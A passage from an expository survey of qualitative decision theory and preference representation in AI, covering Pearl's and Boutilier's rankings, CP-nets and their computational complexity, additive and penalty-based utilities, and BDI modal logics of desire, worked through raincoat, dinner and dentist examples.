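Pearl applies the theory to an umbrella example of Boutilier's. Being in the rain without an umbrella has rank −1, and every other outcome has rank 0. Rain has surprise 1 under a clear sky and 0 under a cloudy one. If it is cloudy, leaving the umbrella to chance has rank −1 and taking it has rank 0, so you ought to take it. Under a clear sky both options have rank 0, so it no longer follows that you ought to take it.

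The same calculation implies that someone without an umbrella under a cloudy sky ought to stop the rain. Pearl calls this advice useless and blames the lack of information about what the person can control. Boutilier rules out the advice by treating rain as uncontrollable. Pearl would instead represent the information about control in a causal network, a graph that records which facts directly affect which others.

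He needs this network in any case, because what an agent should do can depend on how it learned something. In his example, a robot complains that a room is dark, and a second robot tells it to push the light switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down. Both pieces of advice are right, because the first robot's reply changes the most likely explanation for the darkness. At first, that is a normal switch in the down position. If the switch is up and the room is still dark, the switch must work the other way round.

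Pearl's theory requires much more from the user than QDT does. The user has to place surprise and utility on a common scale, and someone has to supply the causal network. The user also has to say how unlikely and how terrible being hit is, because if its surprise is 3 instead of 2, the risk no longer outweighs the five minutes by an order of magnitude, and the obligation to use the crosswalk disappears. Boutilier argues that a system with such requirements isn't truly qualitative.

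The scale is also coarse. With ε at 1/100, a crossing ten times safer than another may have the same rank, and then the theory gives no reason to choose it. The ordinary raincoat utilities, from 0 to 3, also don't differ by an order of magnitude, so in that example there is nothing the agent ought to do.

The freeway example, however, requires some comparison between likelihood and utility. Boutilier accepts this and suggests that users could supply the comparison through commands. A user who tells a robot to run across a street to save three minutes while fetching coffee implies that the time is worth the risk. The robot can then infer that running is also worth the risk when a courier deadline depends on it. Tan and Pearl also moved toward comparing likelihood with utility. According to Boutilier, their first system, like his, closed the facts under defaults before consulting preferences,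 but their refined version also takes account of surprising worlds that are extremely good or bad.

### Whether to look first

An agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty before it acts. In QDT, an observation has value for a cautious agent if one of its possible results would mean that the agent's current choice is no longer a best cautious choice. The raincoat agent takes its coat when it doesn't know the weather. If it phones the weather office and learns that rain is impossible, it will leave the coat at home, so the call has value. An optimistic agent would leave the coat at home without calling, so the call has value for that agent because it might learn that it will rain.

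Two observations can have value together even when neither has any alone. Suppose a cautious agent is deciding whether to take its coat, and it could get wet from rain or from garden sprinklers. Ruling out only one wouldn't change its decision, because the other could still get it wet. If it rules out both, it can leave the coat behind.

Boutilier can compare two observations by how good the worst outcome could become after each, but he can't measure how much an observation is worth. With utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that learns the weather in advance gets 3 on dry days and 1 on wet ones. If the chance of rain is 1/2, the agent averages 2 with a perfect forecast and 1.5 without one, so the forecast is worth 0.5. If the chance of rain is 1/100, the forecast is worth only 0.01 and may not justify a phone call. In QDT the call has value in both cases, as long as the agent's beliefs allow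 for both rain and dry weather.

Boutilier's definition covers only facts that the agent's beliefs, including its default conclusions, leave open. Under this definition, an agent at the edge of the freeway has no reason to look if it assumes by default that no car is coming. On Pearl's scale it does have a reason, because running without looking has rank −1, while looking first and running only if the road is clear has rank 0. This assumes that looking reliably reveals any approaching car.

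## Compact representation: CP-nets, weighted desires and structured utilities

The decision rules in the previous section all require someone to supply a preference order. Twenty yes-or-no statements already give over a million outcomes, so Doyle and Wellman concluded that people need a language for referring directly to whole classes of outcomes.

In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) consider shoppers and other untrained users, who often lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to describe their preferences in detail. They want a preference language that users find natural, that keeps descriptions short, and that a program can reason with efficiently. All-else-equal statements are natural, but Boutilier and colleagues knew of no computational results for Doyle and Wellman's logic of such statements. Their own language, which dates from 1999, restricts what users can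 say so that some of the reasoning is fast.

### The raincoat as a CP-net

To build a CP-net, the user first names each variable's *parents*, the other variables that can affect which of its values the user prefers. The user then fills in a table for each variable, with one row for every combination of the parents' values. Each row ranks the variable's own values, all else equal. The CP-net consists of these tables and a graph with arrows from parents to children. The graph looks like a Bayesian network, but its arrows show which preferences depend on which variables and carry no probabilities.

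In the raincoat example, the weather has no parents, and the coat has the weather as its parent:

| Variable | Parent's value | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| weather | (no parent) | dry over rain |
| coat | rain | coat over no coat |
| coat | dry | no coat over coat |

A user who leaves other variables out of a row claims that they make no difference to the preference. If the dog's fleas are a third variable and the coat's only parent is the weather, the agent must want its coat in the rain whether or not the dog has fleas. Boutilier and colleagues call this *conditional preferential independence*. It is the preferential independence of decision analysis, except that it must hold only when the parents' values are fixed.

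An *improving flip* changes one variable to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. Suppose it is raining and the agent has no coat on. One sequence of improving flips is to put the coat on (second row), change the weather to dry (first row) and then take the coat off (third row). No flip improves on the final outcome, dry weather without a coat. The sequence goes through all four outcomes from worst to best, so it gives the agent's whole original ranking.

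Boutilier and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that such a small net can rank every outcome. In their own example, which has the same form, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup and wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup.

The net also gives the weather priority over a suitable coat, although the user never stated this. Being dry with a coat violates the coat preference, and being in the rain with a coat violates the weather preference. The net ranks the first outcome higher because the weather row applies with the coat held fixed, even when the change of weather makes the coat unsuitable. In general, violating a parent's preference is worse than violating the preference of one of its children.

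### What the short description leaves out

A variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k rows, so twenty variables with at most two parents each need at most 80 rows. If the graph has no cycles, they need at most 1 + 2 + 18 × 4 = 75, because some variable has no parents and another has at most one. At one question a second, the user can fill in these 75 rows in 75 seconds, compared with twelve days for a list of all outcomes.

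The saving depends on how much the preferences interact. If each variable depended on all the variables before it, the tables would have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 524,288 = 1,048,575 rows, one fewer than the number of outcomes.

A short description usually also leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. If none of the twenty variables has a parent, the user needs only twenty rows, but the net ranks one outcome above another only if the first is at least as good on every variable. About 0.6% of all pairs meet this condition. In the earlier example of an agent that wants to be out of the rain and to have a dog without fleas, such a net doesn't rank being dry with fleas against being in the rain without fleas, and neither did the bare goals.

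A CP-net cannot directly state the comparison "no rain over no fleas" from Doyle, Shoham and Wellman's logic, because the comparison involves two variables and each row of a CP-net compares outcomes that differ in only one. Later extensions add such statements. In TCP-nets, the user can say which of two variables matters more, either always or only under some condition. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a traveller who cares more about getting a better seat than a preferred airline on a night flight.

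### Finding the best outcome

Most uses of preferences require a good choice, but not always a full ranking. In an acyclic net, a program can find the best outcome by visiting parents before children and giving each variable its preferred value. In the raincoat net, it chooses dry weather and then no coat. The program doesn't change variables that are already fixed, so if it is raining, it only consults the coat's table and chooses the coat.

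The proof applies the procedure to any outcome that agrees with the fixed values. Each step either changes nothing or makes an improving flip, and the result is the same whatever the starting point. The final outcome is therefore better than every other outcome with those fixed values. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of variables.

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with software that displays medical records. A record has six parts, such as a CT image, an X-ray and a doctor's notes, and there are 432 ways to display them. The doctor who writes the record specifies how to display each part depending on how others are displayed. At first the software hides the CT image, so it shows the X-ray with its regions marked. If a reader zooms in on part of the CT image, the software treats that choice as fixed and repeats the procedure, which now shows the plain X-ray and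 a summary of the notes.

This works because each of the reader's choices fixes a variable. Constraints that rule out combinations are harder to handle. Suppose a shop cannot put its best screen on its lightest laptop. The program must then look for a laptop that no other available laptop beats, and may have to compare many pairs. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) shows that even checking one candidate can be as hard as the hardest comparisons described below. Counting only improving sequences that stay within the available laptops removes this difficulty, but it changes the meaning of "better", because one available laptop may beat another only through a sequence that includes a model the shop doesn't sell.

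### Comparing two outcomes

One outcome *dominates* another if it is better in every preference order that fits the net. In an acyclic net, this holds exactly when a sequence of improving flips leads from the second outcome to the first. If there is no such sequence, some order that fits the net ranks the second above the first.

Finding the sequence can require a search. In one example, someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They want a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't. Improving flips lead from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt to a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt if the jacket is changed first and then the shirt. Changing the trousers to black is also an improvement, but the second outfit then can't be reached, because no improving flip changes them back to white.

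Improving sequences can also be long, since a variable may have to flip back and forth to allow changes in its children. Boutilier and colleagues construct a chain of variables, each the parent of the next, where the only improving sequence between two outcomes has many more flips than the outcomes have differences. With 21 variables, the outcomes differ in 11 places and the sequence has 121 flips.

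The table gives the known results for variables with two values. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and their solutions can be too long to check quickly.

| Task | Kind of net | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| find the best outcome | acyclic | linear time |
| decide whether one outcome dominates another | tree (at most one parent each) | quadratic time |
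| the same | no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows | polynomial time, for a bounded number of parents |
| the same | at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| the same | any, including cyclic | PSPACE-complete |
| decide whether a given outcome can be improved | any | polynomial time |
| decide whether the net is consistent | any, including cyclic | PSPACE-complete |

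For acyclic nets in general, comparison is at least NP-hard, but Boutilier and colleagues leave open whether it is harder than that.

The proofs depend on a connection with planning. An improving flip works like an action in STRIPS. The rule "coat over no coat, given rain" becomes an action whose preconditions are rain and no coat, and whose effect is a coat. One outcome then dominates another exactly when a plan leads from the second to the first. Boutilier and colleagues used this translation to borrow results and algorithms from planning.

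Goldsmith and colleagues translate in the other direction, from planning problems to CP-nets. A STRIPS action can have several effects, while a flip changes one variable, so they first split each action into a series of actions with one effect each. They then turn each of these into a preference rule. These rules don't form a CP-net, because a CP-net must state a preference in every row, and a planning problem may have no action for some rows. So they add a copy of every variable and make each change in two steps, first in the copy and then in the variable itself. A fast method for comparing outcomes in every CP-net would therefore also solve STRIPS planning quickly, and STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete.

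This is awkward for anyone who hoped to use preferences to choose between plans, since comparing the outcomes of two plans can be as hard as making a plan. But the nets in the proof are unlike those a user would write. Each copied variable has every other variable as a parent, and Goldsmith and colleagues write the conditions as logical formulas, which can be exponentially shorter than full tables. They don't know whether the problem remains PSPACE-complete when every variable has only a few parents. Some difficulty remains even then, because Boutilier and colleagues prove NP-completeness using nets in which no variable has more than six parents.

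### When a weaker comparison is enough

A shop can list products for a customer without proving that each is better than the next, as long as it never lists a product above one that the customer's CP-net ranks higher. Boutilier and colleagues call the weaker question of whether one product can be listed above another an *ordering query*.

To find an order for two outcomes that is consistent with an acyclic CP-net, a program looks for a variable that differs between them while all its ancestors have the same values in both. If the first outcome has the preferred value of that variable, the net cannot rank the second above the first. The test always allows at least one of the two orders, and it takes time linear in the number of variables. A program can use it to sort a list without contradicting the net. For 1,000 products with 20 variables, this takes about half a million comparisons of 20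 steps each.

The price is that the list also contains rankings that nobody stated. Add a main course to the dinner example. The diner prefers meat to fish, and doesn't want two fish courses, so they prefer fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish. The wine depends on the soup as before. The net ranks every pair of dinners except one:

- fish with vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only the preference about the main course
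- meat with vegetable soup and white wine, which violates the preferences about soup and wine

The test puts the meat dinner first because the main course is the first difference between the two. The opposite order would fit the net equally well.

Ordering queries have also been used in agent programming. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) deals with programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions, which can adopt a goal without all its details, such as "go to a restaurant and order a meal". The example agent knows of two restaurants and eight possible meals. By default, languages of this type use the first option that applies. The agent would therefore walk to the Italian restaurant and order vegetable soup, fish and white wine because the programmer's ordering of plans and facts puts that option first, even though it is already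 in the French restaurant.

Mohajeriparizi and colleagues let the programmer state preferences as rules alongside the agent's beliefs, and the agent fills in any details missing from its goal with an option that no other beats. With the dinner preferences above, it would order meat, fish soup and white wine. The method only has to consider those missing details, so the number of variables stays small. At the time, none of the main languages for such agents included preferences.

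An extension of CP-nets allows a preference to hold "regardless of" certain variables. For example, "dry over rain, regardless of fleas" ranks dry weather with fleas above rain without fleas. This gives the weather complete priority over the fleas, so the statement suits only a user who would never accept rain to be rid of them.

### Cycles and ties

Some ordinary preferences can't be represented by an acyclic CP-net. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine if the dish is meat and white if it is fish, but also prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, so each variable is the other's parent. The net is still consistent. It ranks both matching meals above both mismatched ones, but doesn't rank the two matching meals against each other.

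The agent that wants to sell its house and buy another, but not to do only one, has preferences of the same form. A CP-net can represent them, but it cannot express that doing both is better than doing neither, because those outcomes differ in two variables. The procedure for finding the best outcome cannot start, because the preferred value of each variable depends on the value of the other.

Other cycles are inconsistent. Suppose a diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, but prefers white wine if the dish is meat and red if it is fish. Starting from meat with red wine, they would improve the meal by changing to white wine, then to fish, then to red wine, and then to meat, which returns them to the original meal.

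Two yes-or-no variables allow 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes, and 8 of them need a cyclic net. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a proof that the share of rankings acyclic nets can represent shrinks exponentially as the number of variables grows. Boutilier and colleagues had found acyclic nets natural and effective in applications such as the medical records. In other domains, they had found it hard to construct cyclic nets that made intuitive sense, because all the variables in a cycle have to be equally important. A designer can also merge the variables of a cycle into one. For the house, the user would then rank the four values of a single variable. This is manageable for two variables, but it loses the compactness of the net if the cycle is large.

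Indifference causes a related problem. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it rains as long as its coat suits the weather. The natural encoding, which marks dry and rain as equally good in the first row of the raincoat net and leaves the other rows unchanged, is inconsistent. It makes dry without a coat better than dry with one, which is as good as rain with one, which is better than rain without one, which is as good as dry without one. Dry without a coat would then have to be better than itself. Indifference over a variable is safe if the preferences over its children don't depend on which of the tied values holds.

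### Adding up utilities

With a utility function, comparing two outcomes only requires comparing two numbers. The function must itself have a short description, though, or the user is back to assigning a million numbers. The simplest solution is an *additive* utility function, in which each variable contributes its own amount:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Twenty yes-or-no variables then need twenty weights. Boutilier and colleagues mention that engineers often assume this form in design problems and ask users only for the weights.

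The assumption is that a change in one variable always adds or subtracts the same amount. The raincoat agent's original utilities violate this assumption, because putting on the coat lowers the total from 3 to 2 in dry weather but raises it from 0 to 1 in the rain.

Replacing the coat variable with the earlier variable m, "my coat suits the weather", makes the utility additive. If being dry is worth 2 and having a suitable coat is worth 1, the four outcomes get utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0, as before. So whether an agent's utility is additive depends on how one describes the outcomes, just as its goals do.

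An additive function can fail to represent an agent's preferences even if no single preference ever reverses. Suppose an agent always prefers dry weather to rain and no fleas to fleas, but minds rain more than fleas without a coat and fleas more than rain with one. The weight for the weather would have to be both larger and smaller than the weight for the fleas. Additive utility therefore requires fixed tradeoffs between variables, a much stronger condition than each variable being a goal.

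A compromise is to add up functions of small groups of variables, such as one for the coat and weather together and another for the fleas. This allows any interaction within a group but none between the two groups.

### Computing a utility function from all-else-equal statements

A program can also compute utilities that fit the user's statements. McGeachie and Doyle, in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, give algorithms that do this for any finite set of yes-or-no variables. The statements can compare conditions that involve several variables, such as "no rain over no fleas", which the rows of a CP-net cannot do.

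The raincoat example shows how such a computation is possible. Each outcome is a point, and each comparison that a statement makes is an arrow from the better outcome to the worse. "Dry over rain" gives two arrows, one between the outcomes with a coat and one between those without. The two statements about the coat give one arrow each. Each outcome then gets the number of arrows in the longest path that starts from it. Rain without a coat has no arrows leading from it and gets 0, rain with a coat gets 1, dry with a coat gets 2 and dry without one gets 3. If the arrows form no cycle, a better outcome always gets a higher number than a worse one, because its longest path includes at least one more arrow.

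The graph has a point for every outcome, so with twenty variables it is as large as the list the user wanted to avoid, although the program builds it instead of the user. McGeachie and Doyle, in *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, point out that direct constructions take exponential time in the worst case. Their more efficient method looks for groups of variables that are independent of each other, then searches for a way to satisfy the remaining constraints. If twenty variables fall into five independent groups of four, the program can use five graphs with 16 points each, or 80 points in all.

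The program then has to decide how much weight each group gets. Suppose the raincoat function u₁, with values from 3 to 0, covers the coat and weather, and u₂ is 1 without fleas and 0 with them. The total is

u = t₁u₁ + t₂u₂, with positive weights t₁ and t₂.

Any positive weights satisfy the statements about rain, coats and fleas taken separately. Adding the strict statement "no rain over no fleas" restricts the weights. With a coat on, dry weather with fleas must be better than rain without fleas, so 2t₁ > t₁ + t₂, or t₁ > t₂. Without a coat, the requirement is 3t₁ > t₂, which is weaker. The weights t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 1 satisfy both.

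The result is one of many utility functions that fit the statements. If the user hasn't said how rain compares with fleas, the weights could be 1 and 1 as well as 1 and 2. For an agent with its coat on, equal weights make dry with fleas and rain without fleas equally good, while weights of 1 and 2 make rain without fleas better. The program has to choose one pair of weights, so its choice is not evidence of which outcome the user prefers.

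In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, McGeachie (2007) lets users supply some of the missing information directly. In his example, a man shopping for a laptop says that a 3 GHz machine for $1,500 is better than a 3.4 GHz machine for $2,000, and later that weight matters more than price. Traditionally, a decision analyst would first settle which attributes matter and which are independent, then ask about a series of gambles. McGeachie's program can produce a provisional utility function from what the man has said so far and revise it when he says more.

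A statement such as "colour is five times as important as price" becomes a condition on rates of change, with utility rising five times as fast when colour improves as when price improves. This meaning is exact but depends on the units. Measuring price in cents instead of dollars divides the rate for price by 100, and the same statement then means something different, so someone has to fix the scales before the ratio can express what the user means.

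### Desires with penalties and rewards

Desires can also have numerical weights. In the *utilitarian desires* approach, each desire lowers utility if the agent violates it, or raises utility if the agent fulfils it. For example, violating "out of the rain" might lower utility by 3 and violating "no fleas" by 2.

| Outcome | Penalties | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| dry, no fleas | none | 0 |
| dry, fleas | 2 | −2 |
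| rain, no fleas | 3 | −3 |
| rain, fleas | 3 + 2 | −5 |

Treated as goals without penalties, the two desires left the middle outcomes unranked. The penalties rank being dry with fleas above the other middle outcome. If the penalties were equal, the two outcomes would tie, as they did under Boutilier's suggestion to count violations in System Z.

The penalties also rank outcomes that differ in other respects. If we include the coat, there are eight outcomes and 28 pairs, of which the bare goals ranked only 10. The penalties strictly rank 24 pairs and leave 4 ties, each between outcomes that differ only in the coat. These ties come from the assumption that anything the desires don't mention has no value. That assumption is false for the raincoat agent, so its designer would have to add desires about the coat.

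The other assumptions are that one scale measures both losses and that losses add up. Suppose being late also carries a penalty of 2. A dry agent that is late and has a dog with fleas then has a utility of −4, which is worse than the −3 for rain alone. If only the largest penalty counted, rain would be worse. The three penalties the user stated don't settle which rule is right. Wellman and Doyle made a similar objection to giving every goal a fixed amount of utility.

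An unconditional desire gives the same ranking of outcomes whether satisfying it earns a reward or violating it incurs a penalty, because switching between the two shifts the utility of every outcome by the same amount. The choice does matter for conditional desires. Suppose an agent loses 2 units of utility for being in the rain and wants a coat when it rains. If the second desire is a penalty of 3 for having no coat in the rain, then rain with a coat is worth −2 and dry weather is worth 0. If it is a reward of 3 for having a coat in the rain, then rain with a coat is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to dry weather and would go out in the rain to fulfil its desire for a coat. Most people who say "I want my coat if it rains" mean the penalty.

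In an acyclic CP-net with yes-or-no variables, penalties can also replace the difficult comparisons. Each variable incurs a penalty when it takes the less preferred value in the row that applies, and this penalty must be larger than the sum of its children's penalties. An outcome's score is minus the sum of its penalties. An improving flip removes the variable's own penalty and adds at most those of its children, so it always raises the score. In the raincoat net, a penalty of 1 for the coat and 2 for the weather gives the four outcomes scores of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which rank them correctly.

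The agent can now compare any two outcomes by adding up their penalties, but the choice of penalties again settles questions that the net left open. In the dinner example, penalties of 4 for the main course, 2 for the soup and 1 for the wine give −4 for the unranked fish dinner and −3 for the meat dinner. Penalties of 4, 3 and 2 also meet the condition, but they give −4 and −5, which reverses the order. Such numerical scores are common in problems with many constraints, where *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) describes soft constraints, which express preferences quantitatively, as the main tool for handling preferences.

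Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2003), in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires*, interpret desires without numbers, using the normality order again. On their reading, "in context A, I desire B" compares only the most normal worlds. The best of the most normal worlds with A and B must be better than the most normal worlds with A but without B. Suppose it normally rains when the sky is overcast. Under an overcast sky, the raincoat agent then desires its coat, because it compares rain with a coat to rain without one. It also desires dry weather, although it expects rain. Boutilier's procedure treats the expected rain as a fixed belief, so dry weather is no longer one of the agent's goals.

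### Utilities for outcomes and utilities for gambles

Boutilier and colleagues left risk out when they designed CP-nets, and utilities computed from a CP-net or from all-else-equal statements don't measure attitudes to risk either. The longest-path method gives the raincoat outcomes the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 only because it counts arrows. The utilities 11, 10, 9 and 0 fit the same three statements, but with them the agent should take its coat at a much lower chance of rain.

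McGeachie's tradeoff ratios don't determine an agent's attitude to gambles either. Any smooth increasing transformation of a utility function multiplies the rates for colour and price by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same even though the agent's attitude to gambles can change. Penalties can guide choices under uncertainty if the user means them as real amounts, so that a sure loss of 1 is as bad as a one-in-three chance of losing 3. To find out whether the user means this, someone has to ask about gambles, as decision analysts do.

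## Desire as a modal operator in models of agents

A preference order records which outcomes an agent likes better, but not what the agent has decided to do. A planning program's goal covers both, because the program treats the goal state as worth having and keeps working towards it. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, points out that such a program never drops its goal for being a bad one, though people often drop theirs. For example, someone planning a long holiday lists places to visit, finds that the fares and travelling time are excessive, and cuts some of the places, though they may still wish to see them.

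Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, give a similar example. Someone who likes sushi intends to eat it today at a particular restaurant, hears that the fish may not be fresh, and orders something else. The person has dropped the intention but likes sushi as much as before.

People can also commit to one option when their desires don't favour either. In *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng et al., 2023), people played navigation games with two equally desirable destinations. Across four experiments, they showed signs of commitment, such as persisting with one destination, that agents driven only by desire did not.

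### Belief, desire and intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are partial plans that an agent is committed to, and that they can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. AI researchers turned this idea into *BDI* (belief-desire-intention) models, whose logics have a modal operator for each attitude.

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention from operators for belief and goals. Roughly, an intention is a goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. In a more relaxed version, the agent may also drop the goal when a stated reason for it lapses, for example when a customer cancels an order.

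Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, give intention an operator of its own. How long an intention lasts is then a separate question, and different agents can answer it differently. Suppose an agent intends to deliver a part:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps the intention until it believes it has delivered the part.
- A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it stops believing that delivery is possible.
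- An *open-minded* agent gives up if delivery is no longer one of its goals.

Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that no intention lasts forever and prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has delivered the part. The agent must eventually drop the intention, and it can do so only by believing that it has succeeded. This result does not depend on the agent's ability to deliver parts, so if delivery is impossible, the agent can satisfy the axioms only by coming to believe something false.

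Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the proof doesn't require the agent to act on its intentions. They then prove a more useful theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and keeps its expectations after each action. Such an agent also comes to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it has.

### The desire operator

Let DES(φ) mean "the agent desires that φ". To interpret it, one assigns to each world w a set of worlds that are *desire-accessible* from w, meaning roughly the worlds the agent would like to be in. Then

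DES(φ) is true at w exactly when φ is true in every world that is desire-accessible from w.

Rao and Georgeff's operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND work in the same way, each with its own set of accessible worlds. The worlds also develop over time, so the agent's attitudes can change.

The standard axioms for such an operator are called K and D:

- K: if DES(φ) and DES(φ → ψ), then DES(ψ).
- D: if DES(φ), then not DES(¬φ).

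K follows from the truth condition, because ψ is true in any world where φ and φ → ψ are true. D holds if every world has at least one desire-accessible world. If a world had none, every sentence would count as desired there, since there would be no accessible world in which it was false. Under the rule of *necessitation*, the agent desires every logical truth. Logicians call an operator *normal* if it satisfies K and necessitation. An agent with a normal desire operator desires everything that follows logically from what it desires.

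D is a strange axiom for desires, because people often want incompatible things. Rao and Georgeff therefore speak of goals, which they describe as chosen desires that are consistent with each other and that the agent believes it can achieve. Most "desire" operators in this literature are really goal operators. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg complain in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* that desires are "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity". They note that Wooldridge's 2000 book on BDI agents first allows desires to conflict and then gives them K and D, which rule out conflict.

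### The raincoat in a single accessible world

Suppose that the best of the four raincoat outcomes, being dry without a coat, is the only one desire-accessible from any outcome. As before, p stands for wearing the coat and q for standing in the rain. Both are false in the accessible world, so DES(¬p) and DES(¬q) are true, meaning that the agent desires to have no coat on and to be out of the rain. Boutilier's logic gives the same ideal preferences for this ranking.

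Now it starts to rain. The agent still has the same two desires, and if it can't stop the rain, it can only satisfy the desire not to wear a coat, so it would leave its coat off and end up in the worst outcome. Conditional desires don't help. DES(q → p), "I desire that if I'm in the rain, I have my coat on", is true only because q is false in the accessible world, which also makes DES(q → ¬p) true. The operator therefore can't distinguish this agent from one that would rather get soaked than wear a coat.

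Like a planner's goal, the accessible set only divides outcomes into two groups, so it cannot represent that rain with a coat is better than rain without one. Boutilier's I(p|q) can express this preference because its truth depends on how outcomes below the best ones are ranked.

A designer could let the accessible worlds vary, so that from either rainy outcome the only accessible world is rain with a coat. DES(p) is then true when it rains, so the agent correctly desires to wear a coat. But DES(q) is also true, so the agent in the rain desires to be in the rain. The designer also needs the preference order that the operator was supposed to replace in order to choose the accessible worlds for each situation.

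### Linking goals to beliefs

An agent shouldn't adopt a goal that it believes it can't achieve. To rule this out, Cohen and Levesque require every goal-accessible world to be one of the worlds the agent believes possible. This condition, called *realism*, implies that whatever the agent believes is also one of its goals, because a sentence that is true in every world the agent believes possible is also true in every goal-accessible world.

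An agent that believes it is raining therefore has rain as a goal. Rao and Georgeff object that an agent shouldn't have to adopt the goal that the earth is round, or that the sun will rise, just because it believes these things. One can defend the condition by reading "goal" more loosely, as anything true in all the futures the agent is prepared to choose. It rains in all of those futures, whether or not the agent wants it to. But on this reading, the operator doesn't distinguish what the agent wants from what it merely accepts.

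Cohen and Levesque's worlds are single time-lines in which everything that will happen is fixed. Rao and Georgeff instead use trees with one past and many possible futures, where the branches represent things the agent could choose to do. A *sub-world* is a tree with some of its branches cut off. Their new condition, *strong realism*, requires every belief-accessible world to have at least one goal-accessible sub-world. So whichever of the believed worlds is the real one, it contains a future of the kind the agent wants.

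Suppose an agent is standing in the rain with a coat in its bag and believes the rain will continue. Its belief-accessible world has one branch where it puts on the coat and another where it doesn't. If the goal-accessible world keeps only the first branch, wearing the coat is a goal. Getting out of the rain can also be a goal if there is a bus shelter nearby, but being out of the rain now cannot, because removing future branches doesn't change the present. These results fit the agent's situation much better than those with a single accessible world, but strong realism doesn't determine which branches to keep, so someone still has to decide that the branch with the coat is better.

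Each belief-accessible world must have a sub-world among the goal-accessible worlds, but there can also be goal-accessible worlds that are not sub-worlds of any belief-accessible world. Rao and Georgeff use these additional worlds to answer the best-known objection to modal logics of goals.

### The side-effect problem

A patient wants a dentist to fill her tooth and believes that it will hurt. Let F mean that her tooth gets filled and H that it hurts. In a logic with realism and K, one can argue as follows:

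1. The patient has the goal of a filled tooth: GOAL(F).
2. She believes that if it gets filled, it will hurt: BEL(F → H).
3. By realism, everything she believes is one of her goals: GOAL(F → H).
4. By K, steps 1 and 3 give GOAL(H).

So the patient has the goal of being in pain, a result called the *side-effect problem*. According to Dignum and colleagues, many BDI logics even include this result as an axiom, so that an agent that has the goal φ and believes φ → ψ also has the goal ψ.

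The consequence would be harmless if GOAL(H) meant only that pain occurs in every future she is willing to choose. But agents act on their goals, so one that had pain as a goal would turn down an anaesthetic. If the filling turned out not to hurt, it would look for some other way to get hurt.

Cohen and Levesque accept the conclusion for goals but aim to avoid it for intentions. On their definition, the patient intends a goal only if she will keep it until she believes she has achieved it or never can. If she later hears of a painless method, she no longer believes that a filling has to hurt. She then drops the pain from her goals but keeps the filling, which means she never intended the pain.

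Rao and Georgeff reply that this works only if the patient's belief changes. If she always believes that fillings hurt, she keeps the goal of pain as long as she keeps the goal of the filling, and both count as intended under the definition. The definition also makes intentions depend on what happens later. Two patients may feel the same about pain today, but if one of them will read about a new anaesthetic next week and stop believing that fillings hurt, only the other intends the pain.

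Rao and Georgeff themselves reject step 3. They give the patient a goal-accessible world in which the dentist fills her tooth and it doesn't hurt, although she believes this can't happen. A sentence has to be true in every goal-accessible world to be a goal, so adding a world can remove goals but never create one. This world removes the goal of pain and leaves the goal of the filling. This works however firmly she believes that fillings hurt, and she can still use that belief when she plans, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her.

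The same device works for intentions. Its weakness is that the logic permits the extra world without requiring it. In other models that satisfy the same axioms, the patient has pain as a goal. Her beliefs and preferences don't determine which kind of model is right, so whoever builds the model has to decide which side effects she doesn't want.

Strong realism also does not stop the logical consequences of an agent's goals from becoming goals, because this follows from K and necessitation, whatever the agent believes. "The dentist fills my tooth" implies "the dentist fills my tooth or pulls it out", so a patient who has the first as a goal also has the second. Boutilier's "help or kill" is the same kind of result.

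Giving up normal operators avoids both problems. Rao and Georgeff mention this option but don't take it. In Brian Chellas's *minimal models*, each world has a list of propositions instead of a set of accessible worlds, and the agent desires exactly what is on the list. The list can include the filling without including the pain or the disjunction "fills or pulls out". Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, also reject normal modal logic for intentions and argue that this results in a much simpler model.

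A list of this kind supports almost no inferences. If an agent's list contains only the conjunction "be out of the rain and have a dog without fleas", it doesn't follow that the agent desires to be out of the rain. The designer has to add rules for any inferences that seem right.

A normal modal operator makes every conjunct of a desire a desire, and there are good reasons not to assume this in general. In *The absence of a logic of desire*, Schwarz says he would like to be beaten up and receive a billion dollars in compensation, but he has no desire to be beaten up. Doyle and colleagues had a similar case, in which an agent wants to sell its house and buy another but doesn't want to do only one of them. Schwarz explains his example by his beliefs. He doesn't want to be beaten up partly because he expects no compensation, and he would want it if he were certain of getting the billion dollars.

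### Desires as strong as their least pleasing case

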